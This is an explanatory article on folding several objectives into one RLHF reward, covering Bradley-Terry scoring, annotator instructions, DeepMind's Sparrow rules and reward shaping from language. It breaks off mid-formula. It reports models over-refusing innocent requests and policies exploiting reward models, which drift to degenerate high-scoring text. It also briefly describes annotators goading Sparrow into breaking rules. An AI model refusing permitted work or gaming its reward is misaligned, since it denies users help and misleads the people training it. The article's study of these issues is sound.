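# Specifying several objectives in one reward signal from human feedback

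## How human judgements become a single reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when most people can recognise a good result, such as a clear summary or sound advice, but nobody can write a formula for one. RLHF grew out of earlier work on simulated robots and video games, and became a standard stage in training chat assistants in the early 2020s.

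The training algorithm tries to increase a single number for each output, the *scalar reward*. The people who commission the training usually want answers that are helpful, true and harmless, and often short as well. Each such quality is an *objective*. Combining several objectives into one number without losing or confusing them is a practical problem at every stage, from writing instructions for the *annotators* (the people, or language models used in their place, who judge the outputs) to testing the finished system.

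### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard pipeline as OpenAI ran it. The team began with GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a *reward model* to those rankings. This is a second language model, altered to take in a prompt and an answer and return one number. Finally, the model being trained, called the *policy*, wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges the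 answers in this last step, though a team can collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process.

The reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged that having a person score all of it would take far too much work. They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people compared two results more consistently than they scored one. Rankings also yield more data, since nine ranked outputs contain 36 pairs, while rating each output would give only nine data points.

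The last step also needs a brake. If the algorithm did nothing but raise the reward model's score, the policy would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) prints samples from such a run, in which a model rewarded for the sentiment of its text continued a sentence about a woman's love with strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty:

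total reward = reward model's score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Teams differ on how large a penalty they need. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ at 0.001 and suspected that they could have left the penalty out. Yet the same team at Anthropic showed that a reward model's score can mislead. They split their comparisons into halves, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores for the policy agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored it higher than the other did.

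### From choices to scores

Annotators supply choices, and the algorithm needs scores. The bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The Bradley-Terry model then states:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The prediction is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues point out, and by the conversion that Bai and colleagues use, a gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

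Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from annotators' choices. For each labelled pair, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the procedure adjusts the model to reduce it. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

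Only the difference between two scores affects the predictions. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The difference measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. If every annotator finds A very slightly better, the labels are the same as if every annotator found B dreadful. Bai and colleagues let annotators report the strength of a preference, but used these ratings only to discard the weakest comparisons and treated the rest as two-way choices of equal weight.

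The formula held up reasonably well on pairs that the reward model had not trained on. These pairs were grouped by score gap to measure how often annotators had preferred the higher-scoring output. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators preferred the higher-scoring output somewhat more often than its scores implied.

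Underneath lies an assumption that Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, spell out: a hidden reward function exists, it gives every output one number, and it governs what annotators choose. With many annotators the fitted scores average over people, and the result may match the preferences of none of them. The disagreement is not small. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The match with the 73% above is a coincidence: two people who each independently pick A 73% of the time agree on only 61% of occasions.)

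### From one task to three objectives

Assuming a single hidden score was fairly harmless in the early experiments, because each had only one task. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. After about 700 comparisons, the robots performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour to make.

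Even the task of making Hopper travel had two objectives. The contractors' instructions put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker. The contractors combined the two in their heads and clicked on a clip.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this line of work into a research agenda. A reward model would learn from a user what to achieve, and an agent would learn how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The agenda assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. It covered only one agent and one user, and left out the question of whose preferences should count and how to trade them off. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) still concerned a single task. Annotators picked the better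 summary of a Reddit post, and the reward model predicted the log odds of that choice.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that a general-purpose assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and others adopted the three terms. Under their definitions, a helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses only as much confidence as its record justifies, and does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

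Askell and colleagues knew that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would conflict, and wrote that the best behaviour would be a compromise. Some conflicts are between people, as when a user wants help with a bomb to use on somebody else. Others arise within one person's interests, since a truthful answer may hurt the person who asked for it. They suggest that conflicts within one person may be superficial, because if "helpful" means serving someone's best interests all things considered, it already includes avoiding harm and telling the truth. That may be philosophically sound, but it is of limited use to an annotator who is comparing two responses and knows little about the user.

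### One label, several reasons

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A gives the size of a dose, the hours to leave between doses and the daily maximum. Answer B explains that the safe amount depends on body weight, other medicines and liver health, and refers the user to the leaflet or a pharmacist without giving a figure. A is more helpful, but B is less likely to injure a user whose liver disease makes the ordinary maximum too high. Two outputs form a *conflict pair* when each is better than the other on at least one objective.

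An annotator may choose B over A because she was thinking of the liver patient, because she doubted the figure in A, which is a matter of honesty, or because B was shorter and she had been reading long answers all morning. The dataset receives the same entry in every case. Her choice is an *overall verdict*, a single judgement that considers all objectives together, and it doesn't show which objective decided it.

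Adding more annotators does not reveal why they preferred one response to the other. Suppose that 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. The fitted reward gap is 0.41, because sigmoid(0.41) is 0.60. The gap would be the same if all 100 had weighed both helpfulness and harm and found it a close call, or if 60 had considered only helpfulness and 40 only harm.

The gap in reward also doesn't show how much the two answers differ in helpfulness and in risk. Answer A would lead by 0.41 if it gained 3 points for helpfulness and lost 2.59 for risk, but also if it gained 0.5 and lost 0.09. The difference matters for a patient for whom the risk counts double. In the first case, A falls 2.18 points behind, and the policy should be cautious. In the second, A is still 0.32 ahead, and the policy should give the full answer.

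Labels on other prompts narrow the possibilities. A reward model takes the text itself as input, so from enough varied comparisons it can learn which questions call for caution. But it can still go wrong on cases like the dose question. Bai and colleagues found this with a test pair about how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes, including the wrong number of electors. The first counts as the better reply in the test, but the team's reward models scored the second much higher.

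The example is a little unfair because researchers wrote the fluent reply by hand, while the reward models had trained only on machine-written text. But the annotators showed a similar tendency, often preferring answers with web links that did not work. The team had told them that lying isn't helpful but had not expected them to do much fact-checking. An annotator who does not check the maximum dose in answer A may well choose A because it looks helpful, and the label will not show that honesty played no part in the choice.

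A reward model compresses more than the three well-known objectives into a single number. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert adds tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the interface.

### Where words come in

Language can supply some of the missing information, and "natural-language feedback" refers to two ways of using it. One is to state the goals to annotators in words. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a sentence or two per task, while instructions for judging assistants can run to pages. For the dose question, the instruction might be to choose the more helpful answer unless it could lead to injury. The annotator still replies with a click, so the instruction influences the label but isn't recorded in the data.

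The other way is to have annotators reply in words. A *written comment* on answer A might read, "Right maximum, but people with liver disease need less and it doesn't mention them." This identifies the objective and the fault, which the click left out, but somebody has to decide how to turn it into a number. Lambert describes written critiques as a richer signal but harder to collect, and finds that few teams use them extensively. He says almost everyone still trains on pairs with one output marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

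Someone who wants one reward to cover several objectives therefore has to decide first what to tell annotators, and whether to ask them for an overall verdict or a separate judgement on each objective. The next decisions are whether to collect written comments and how to convert them, how to allow for annotators whose standards shift as they work, whether to fit one reward model or several, and how to combine the scores. The practitioner then has to choose a training method, possibly a group-relative one that compares outputs for the same prompt, and find out what trade-off the policy actually learned.

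## Writing the instructions and choosing what annotators report

An annotator comparing two answers has to know what counts as helpful or harmful, whether helpfulness or avoiding harm matters more when they conflict, and what to enter when neither answer is better. Written instructions cover only what their writers foresaw, so annotators use their own judgment for the rest.

### Several objectives in one instruction

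The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues published much of the instructions that contractors used in the final evaluations. The instructions define each objective in a sentence and then give examples. A helpful output follows the user's intention, and the examples include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. Brevity is therefore part of helpfulness, not a separate objective. A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions.

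The worked cases settle questions that the definitions leave open. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail and the model replies that the matter is not totally clear, the reply is evasive rather than plainly false. The instructions still class it as a failure of truthfulness, because the output should refute the premise. The cases also show when a model may invent details. It may make up whatever context it needs for an email to Socrates, but it should not make up an excuse for the sender when drafting a reply to somebody's email.

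For most tasks, the instructions told contractors to rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They could do the opposite only if the helpful output was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes domain such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications. In the painkiller example, the answer with the figure is much more helpful and perhaps only slightly riskier, but the question is medical, so contractors should still prefer the answer without the figure. If two answers about removing a wine stain from a carpet differed in the same ways, contractors should prefer the more helpful one.

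Without that exception, any gain in safety, however small, would outweigh any loss of helpfulness, and an assistant that declined every request would be hard to outrank.

The instructions also cover outputs that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The contractors had to ask which was likelier to harm the end user, and to mark a tie if the task did not make this clear. The labelling interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality as well. A tie could thus mean that two outputs were equally good, or that the annotator could not weigh one kind of harm against another. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before fitting the reward model, so neither kind of tie had any influence on the rewards. (A remedy has existed since 1970, when Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry formula to accommodate ties.)

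All of this applied to the final evaluations. While labelling the training data, the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that rule the answer with the figure ranks higher in the dose comparison, so training would have favoured an answer that the evaluation marked down. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they put helpfulness first in training because the alternative involved teaching the model to refuse some requests, which they left for future work. Applications differ in how much risk they can bear, which is a reason to let each one configure its own refusals. A model that has learned to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. InstructGPT's evaluation scores therefore measure the policy against different priorities from those used to label its training data. The team also revised confusing passages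 in the instructions during the project, so even the training labels were not all made under the same instructions.

Another way to rank objectives is to require only that one of them meet a threshold. In a test of toxicity, the contractors saw the opening of a sentence and several continuations, and judged how toxic each continuation was and how plausibly it followed. If all of them were plausible, the less toxic one ranked higher, even if it was a little less plausible. The printed instructions for this test give plausibility a scale from 0 to 2, but define its points at 1, 4 and 7, and later treat 2 as the score of a plausible output. Such a mistake is easy to make when every objective has its own scale.

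Annotators can find instructions clear and still disagree. All 19 contractors who answered a survey said the instructions made clear what they had to do, yet the contractors often disagreed about which output was better. The team also stopped asking contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", because this took too much guesswork about how a customer would use the text. For example, a toxic sentence does harm in a chatbot but may help train a toxicity filter. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

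### Whose judgement the annotator supplies

In borderline cases, OpenAI's contractors could also ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The answer reflects the contractor's own preference. But OpenAI had picked its contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%, which suggests that it wanted the researchers' preferences.

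Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often mix up roles in this way, and distinguishes three. Under the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Under the *evidence* model, a label is evidence about something independent of the designers, either a fact (is this dose correct?) or a community's opinion (would most people find this offensive?), so designers who disagree with the label have a reason to reconsider. Under the *authority* model, annotators are entitled to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population, and their decision counts whether or not it is correct.

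The annotators' role affects both how to word the question and whom to hire. "Which answer best fits company policy?" suits extension, "Given what you know, is this true?" suits evidence, and "Should the system be able to produce this?" suits authority. Extension requires people who think like the designers, evidence about facts requires people who know the subject, and authority requires a random or representative sample.

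The meaning of disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked to do. When they extend the designers' views or report facts, disagreement is mostly error, and high agreement indicates quality. When they report the range of opinion in a population or decide on its behalf, disagreement is expected, and training annotators to agree removes the information the team set out to collect. If 60 of 100 people find an output offensive, a majority label may be enough for extending the designers' views, but a team collecting evidence about community opinion needs to keep the 60% figure.

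The authority model is the hardest to defend. Designers choose the questions, pay the annotators and decide how to combine the answers, so the annotators' independence is questionable. Coyne replies that an organisation can delegate power to a body that then operates at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. This is possible in principle, but only if the organisation consents and the sample is representative. OpenAI's contractors were selected by a screening test, and among the 19 who reported their details, three-quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. They have no mandate from the public, though their labels may still have value as extension or evidence.

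Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the dose question, a pharmacist can supply evidence on whether the stated maximum is right. Whether an assistant should state doses at all is a policy question that the company can settle itself or hand to a representative panel. Asking annotators for only an overall verdict prevents this division because it combines both judgments in one response.

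### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind divided the task this way for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that can search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) breaks the goals of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow should not make threatening statements, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. Each rule had to make sense on its own because annotators worked with one at a time, trying to talk the model into breaking it and then reporting whether they had succeeded. In a different task, annotators picked the best of several possible replies.

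The team tested whether specific rules gave better data than a general one. Participants held 1,078 conversations with an early version of the agent. In about half, they tried to make it break one specific harm rule, and in the rest, a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. New annotators then rated the conversations against all the rules. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

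Specific rules also directed people to problems they would otherwise have missed. Participants given the general rule seldom tried to get financial advice from the agent, although their list included a rule about it. But at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted the general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Specific rules with one broad rule to catch the rest therefore work better than either alone.

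Asking annotators about each rule also helps the reward model. Glaese and colleagues trained a model that reads the text of a rule together with a conversation and estimates the probability that the conversation breaks the rule. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, the model identified the violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier that labelled whole conversations safe or unsafe. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Some of this gap may come from how the team built the models rather than from the rules, since the rule model generated "Yes" or "No" as text and the classifier used an added output layer.

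The method takes more work, which can be unpleasant. In the comparison experiment, no annotator rated a conversation against more than five rules, to avoid fatigue. For rules on subjects such as stereotypes and insults, the team deliberately collected less data to protect annotators' well-being, and training did not make Sparrow more resistant to breaking those rules. Because the tasks were split, many of the people who picked the best reply had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke them. The 23 rules also have no order of priority, so when a reply keeps one rule by breaking another, or breaks a rule but pleases the annotator, the outcome depends on how the developers add up the scores.

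### Where the principles stop deciding

Even a good list of principles leaves some comparisons unsettled. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measures how many there are and how annotators resolve them. On any pair of answers, each principle favours one answer or neither. The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They are in *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, which makes the answers a conflict pair. They are *indifferent* if none favours either answer. Only a consensus determines the label. In a conflict, the annotator has to decide which principle takes priority, and when the principles are indifferent, she can choose on any grounds.

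The team took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write principles for a chatbot. They include being helpful, avoiding harm, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged which of two answers each principle favoured. The pairs came from the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers annotated for both safety and helpfulness. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, they agreed or favoured neither answer. Each principle favoured neither answer on more than half of the pairs.

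In one of the conflicts, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a job application as a lawyer. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix it. GPT-4o judged that the offer is more helpful and less threatening, while the question serves the common good and avoids posing as professional advice. The human annotator chose the question.

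Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that when the principles don't settle a label, something else does: the instructions, a rule for breaking ties, the method of combining several people's labels, or the annotator's own judgement. To someone inspecting it, a dataset can therefore look as if it follows a list of principles when these other factors determined the decisive choices.

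Buyl and colleagues propose four measures of these choices. *Arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs on which an annotator chooses against the principles. *Supremacy* compares two principles on the pairs where they conflict. If avoiding harm and being helpful conflict on 100 pairs, and the annotator chooses the less harmful answer on 70 of them, the supremacy of avoiding harm over being helpful is 0.70. *Priority* summarizes these results as one number per principle, using the same formula that turns choices into rewards, with principles in place of outputs. A supremacy of 0.70 corresponds to a priority gap of about 0.85, since sigmoid(0.85) is 0.70. *Discrepancy* is the share of principle pairs that two annotators rank in opposite order.

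| Annotator | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy with people, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with people, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (overall verdict) | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
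| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

On the Anthropic data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which is consistent with Anthropic having collected the comparisons to reduce harm. No principle won every conflict. The reward models that the team trained on these labels ranked the principles much as people did. The small language models that the team then trained using those reward models did not, and their rankings were no closer to the human ranking than before training.

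The word "arbitrariness" overstates what the 28.9% figure shows. Anthropic let its annotators use their own ideas of helpfulness and harm, and they never saw the 21 principles. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favour neither answer. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favours, which is why GPT-4o itself scores below 1%. The result for Llama-3 needs even more caution. Random choices would go against the consensus half the time, so a rate of 67% probably has more to do with how a small model handles a question about two labelled answers than with its values. The larger models in the table all date from 2024, and their rankings may not hold for later ones.

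### What a conflict pair reveals about the weights

Supremacy counts which principle won, but not by how much the two answers differed. A small calculation shows why the margin matters. Suppose an annotator's overall verdict follows a weighted sum, with a positive weight w_h on helpfulness and a positive weight w_s on safety. Answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and answer B scores 2 for both. The annotator prefers A, so:

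4w_h + 1w_s > 2w_h + 2w_s, and therefore w_s < 2w_h

The choice shows only that the safety weight is less than twice the helpfulness weight. Someone who weighs the two equally would choose A, and so would someone who hardly cares about safety. If the annotator had preferred B, the safety weight would have to be more than twice as large.

Every conflict pair has a threshold of this kind, which is one answer's lead in helpfulness divided by the other's lead in safety. For A and B it is 2/1. If answer C scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and D scores 2 and 3, the threshold is 1/2, so an annotator who prefers D must give safety more than half the weight she gives helpfulness. If she also prefers A to B, her ratio of safety weight to helpfulness weight is between 0.5 and 2. A third pair with a threshold of 1 would narrow the range further. A team that wants to learn the ratio should therefore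 collect conflict pairs with different thresholds, clustered around the ratio it expects.

When one output in a pair wins on both objectives, choosing it does not reveal the ratio of the weights. An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety beats one that scores 2 and 1 under any positive weights. If choices are noisy, the exact share of people who choose the better answer does contain some information, because its log odds equal 2w_h + w_s under the Bradley-Terry formula. But recovering the ratio from such shares would require many labels per pair and a formula that fits very closely. These pairs can still teach a reward model what helpful or safe text looks like, but not how to trade one against the other.

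The calculation also shows a weakness in the measure of supremacy, which is that the ranking of principles depends on the pairs in the dataset as well as on the people who judged them. An annotator who gives helpfulness and safety equal weight chooses the more helpful response from A and B, where the totals are 5 and 4, and the safer response from C and D, where they are 4 and 5. If most pairs in the dataset were like A and B, she would appear to prioritize helpfulness.

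A strict order of priority amounts to giving the higher objective unlimited weight. OpenAI's exception for much more helpful outputs gave safety a finite weight, but only outside high-stakes domains. No single pair of weights reproduces that instruction, because the ratio between them depends on the domain.

### Steering a controller by the wording of its goal

A developer can try to set the weights on the objectives through the wording of the instruction instead of writing them down. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, tried this on the traffic lights of a simulated four-way intersection. A small OpenAI language model, gpt-4.1-nano, did all the annotating. A program turned stretches of traffic into text that gave the state of the lights, the queue lengths and the number of vehicles that had passed. The prompt listed the objectives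 and stated an overall goal. The language model assessed each of two stretches, compared them, and answered 1 or 2 for the better one, or 0 if it was unsure or found no difference. A reward model learned from these labels, and the controller learned from the reward model.

In one scenario, equal traffic arrived from all four directions, and the objectives were north-south and east-west throughput. When the goal was to balance the two, they were almost equal. When the goal was to prioritise north-south traffic because of buses, the north-south share of throughput rose to 58%. It reached 77% when the goal was to ensure high north-south throughput because there might be emergency vehicles.

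Changing the wording of one sentence shifted the trade-off substantially in the intended direction. However, the two north-south instructions differ in both the verb and the reason, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Wording also has no numerical scale, so a city that wanted a share of 65% would have to find the right phrase by trial and error, much as it would otherwise find the right weight.

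In another scenario the objectives were total throughput and carbon emissions, and the goal was to cut emissions with little or no loss of throughput. Zhao and colleagues compared a controller trained on the language model's labels with one trained on a weighted sum of measured throughput and emissions, using the best of nine weight settings. The controller trained on the labels achieved competitive throughput but emitted about 65 grams of carbon a second, against about 60 for the weighted sum. It did better than controllers trained on either objective alone. Tuning a weighted sum by hand therefore gave a slightly better result in this case, where both objectives are easy to measure. The labels avoided that tuning, and about 20,000 of them cost only 10 to 20 US cents per run.

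On average, the team discarded 44% of the labels because the language model had answered 0. The share was high partly because the procedure selected the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, which are likely to be difficult. Discarding a pair loses nothing if the two stretches of traffic are practically the same, but the model could also answer 0 when one had better throughput and the other lower emissions, and those are exactly the pairs that could determine the ratio between the two objectives. Zhao and colleagues did not report how many discarded pairs were of each kind, which a prompt with separate codes for "no difference" and "cannot decide" would have shown.

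The evidence comes from one simulated intersection, with no human annotators. Nobody checked whether a traffic engineer who asked the controller to "prioritise" a direction would have meant 58%.

### Overall verdicts and separate judgements

A team can ask annotators for an overall verdict, for a separate judgement on each objective, or for both. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and a companion version of the dataset has a single label covering both. To produce the separate labels, annotators first check each answer against 19 categories of harm, and an answer counts as safe only if it is free of risk in all of them. They then say which answer is safer and, separately, which is more helpful. Helpfulness here covers only quality, clarity and relevance, so clear directions for committing a crime can be the more helpful answer and the less safe one. Methods such as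 Safe RLHF can use the separate labels to fit one model to helpfulness and another to harm.

HelpSteer, a dataset Nvidia published in 2023, uses ratings instead of comparisons. Annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings, unlike comparisons, show how far apart two answers are on each attribute, which the thresholds above require. But not every attribute is an objective. More correctness is always better, but the right amount of verbosity depends on the question, so the developer has to decide whether a 4 for verbosity should count for or against an answer.

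Separate judgements require more work from annotators. OpenAI's interface asked for an overall quality score and 11 yes-or-no answers on each output before the contractor ranked the outputs, which comes to 108 entries for nine outputs. Most of the yes-or-no categories were so rare that Ouyang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between models on them. A team that adds a question about a rare fault should also seek out outputs likely to have it, as DeepMind did when it asked participants to provoke violations of one rule.

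But narrow questions can improve agreement among annotators, as Sparrow's figures of 0.53 and 0.37 suggest. That comparison concerned violations of specific harm rules, so it may not carry over to a rating of helpfulness, which is as broad as the overall verdict it would replace.

Asking annotators to rate each attribute separately doesn't guarantee independent ratings, either. People who like something tend to rate it higher on every attribute, which psychologists call the halo effect. An annotator who is impressed by a fluent answer about painkillers may give it 4 for coherence and then, without checking the dose, 4 for correctness too. The two ratings then reflect the same impression, though they look like independent measurements of two objectives. A high correlation between ratings doesn't prove a halo effect, because attributes can be related, as when a wrong answer is also less helpful.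 A better test is to change a single fact in an answer and see whether the ratings for coherence fall along with those for correctness. Giving each attribute to a different annotator prevents one rating from influencing another, but costs more.

The PKU labels suggest that annotators do distinguish between the questions to some extent. Buyl and colleagues compared the order of principles implied by the overall verdicts with the orders implied by the separate helpfulness and safety labels. The overall order differed from the helpfulness order on 25.6% of principle pairs and from the safety order on 32.1%, so they concluded that the overall verdicts had favoured helpfulness. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the gap gives only weak support for that conclusion. The arbitrariness figures also conflict with it, since the overall verdicts, at 14.4%, are closer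 to the safety labels, at 14.0%, than to the helpfulness labels, at 20.0%.

An overall verdict doesn't record the reason behind it, which makes it harder to change priorities later. OpenAI's training labels put helpfulness first. If the company had later wanted rewards that matched its evaluation rule, it would have needed new verdicts on the pairs where the objectives conflicted. If annotators label each objective separately, a team can change the weights and reuse the data.

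When annotators rate each objective separately, their ratings don't show how they would weigh the objectives against each other. Two answers to a question about painkillers can differ in helpfulness and safety by the same amounts as two answers to a question about wine stains. An annotator giving an overall verdict can let safety decide the first comparison and helpfulness the second. Separate ratings leave that decision to whoever combines the scores, and a fixed weight treats both questions alike.

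The two kinds of label are therefore most useful when collected on the same pairs. If an annotator rates A at 4 and 1 and B at 2 and 2, and prefers A overall, the team learns something about how she weighs the objectives that neither the ratings nor the preference would show alone. PKU's separate labels record only which answer is better on each objective, so adding an overall verdict shows which objective prevailed but not how large an advantage it needed. A team can limit overall verdicts to pairs where the objectives conflict, plus a sample of the others to check for carelessness, because when one answer is better on both objectives, the separate judgements already imply the verdict.

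## Turning written comments into reward

Ratings cover only the questions on the form, but an annotator who writes a comment can also name a fault that the form's designers did not think of, explain why it matters and suggest how to fix it. Converting the comment into a reward or another training signal usually loses some of this information.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose an annotator reads an answer about painkillers and writes, "Clear, but too long, and the dose is wrong." The comment contains three statements. The simplest conversion adds a point for praise and subtracts one for criticism:

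clarity +1, brevity −1, correctness −1, total −1

About another answer she writes, "The dose is right, but it's confusing and far too long." That gives:

clarity −1, brevity −1, correctness +1, total −1

Training would treat the two answers as equally good, although the first could poison somebody and the second only needs editing.

Weighting the objectives separates these two answers. If correctness counts five times as much as each of the other two objectives, the first answer totals −5 and the second +3. But an answer that received only the comment "The dose is wrong" also totals −5, because the praise for clarity and the complaint about length in the first comment cancel out. The points also ignore degree, so "too long" counts the same whether the answer has one unnecessary sentence or three unnecessary paragraphs.

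The total also leaves out how to fix the answer. A policy that receives −5 becomes less likely to produce that answer, including its clear explanation. Correcting the dose would have been enough, but the policy may have to try many other answers before it finds that correction.

### Inferring reward from language

One way to get a number from language is to measure how well behaviour matches a description. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) did this for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a system called LEARN. The agent earned a point only for reaching a goal, so it could wander for a long time without learning anything. The researchers paid online workers to write instructions describing three-second clips of human play, and kept 6,870 descriptions. They then trained a neural network to tell matching pairs of clip and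 description from mismatched ones. From each clip, the network received only the share of time the player had spent on each action, not the order of the actions or the picture on the screen.

While the agent plays, the network estimates the probability that the actions so far match the instruction, and subtracts the probability that they don't. Call the result φ. The agent's extra reward at each step depends on how φ has changed:

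language reward = γ × φ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent gains 0.295. If φ then falls back to 0.2, the agent loses about as much, so it cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly starting to follow the instruction and then stopping. Goyal and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the game's own reward remains optimal when the language reward is added.

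On 15 tasks, agents with the language reward averaged 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one. Language sped up learning, but the game's own reward still defined success. A chat assistant has no such reward, so people's words also have to define the goal.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) inferred the goal from unrestricted remarks. In their two-player game, a learner steered a robot that collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, and after each eight-second round the teacher sent the learner chat messages. The researchers collected messages from 104 pairs of people and built artificial learners to replace the human learner.

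An artificial learner first works out what a remark is about. "Good job" concerns everything the robot has just collected, "Top left would have been better" concerns the objects in that corner, and "The light-blue squares are high valued" concerns one kind of object. A standard program then scores how positive or negative the remark is. The last step is a regression:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

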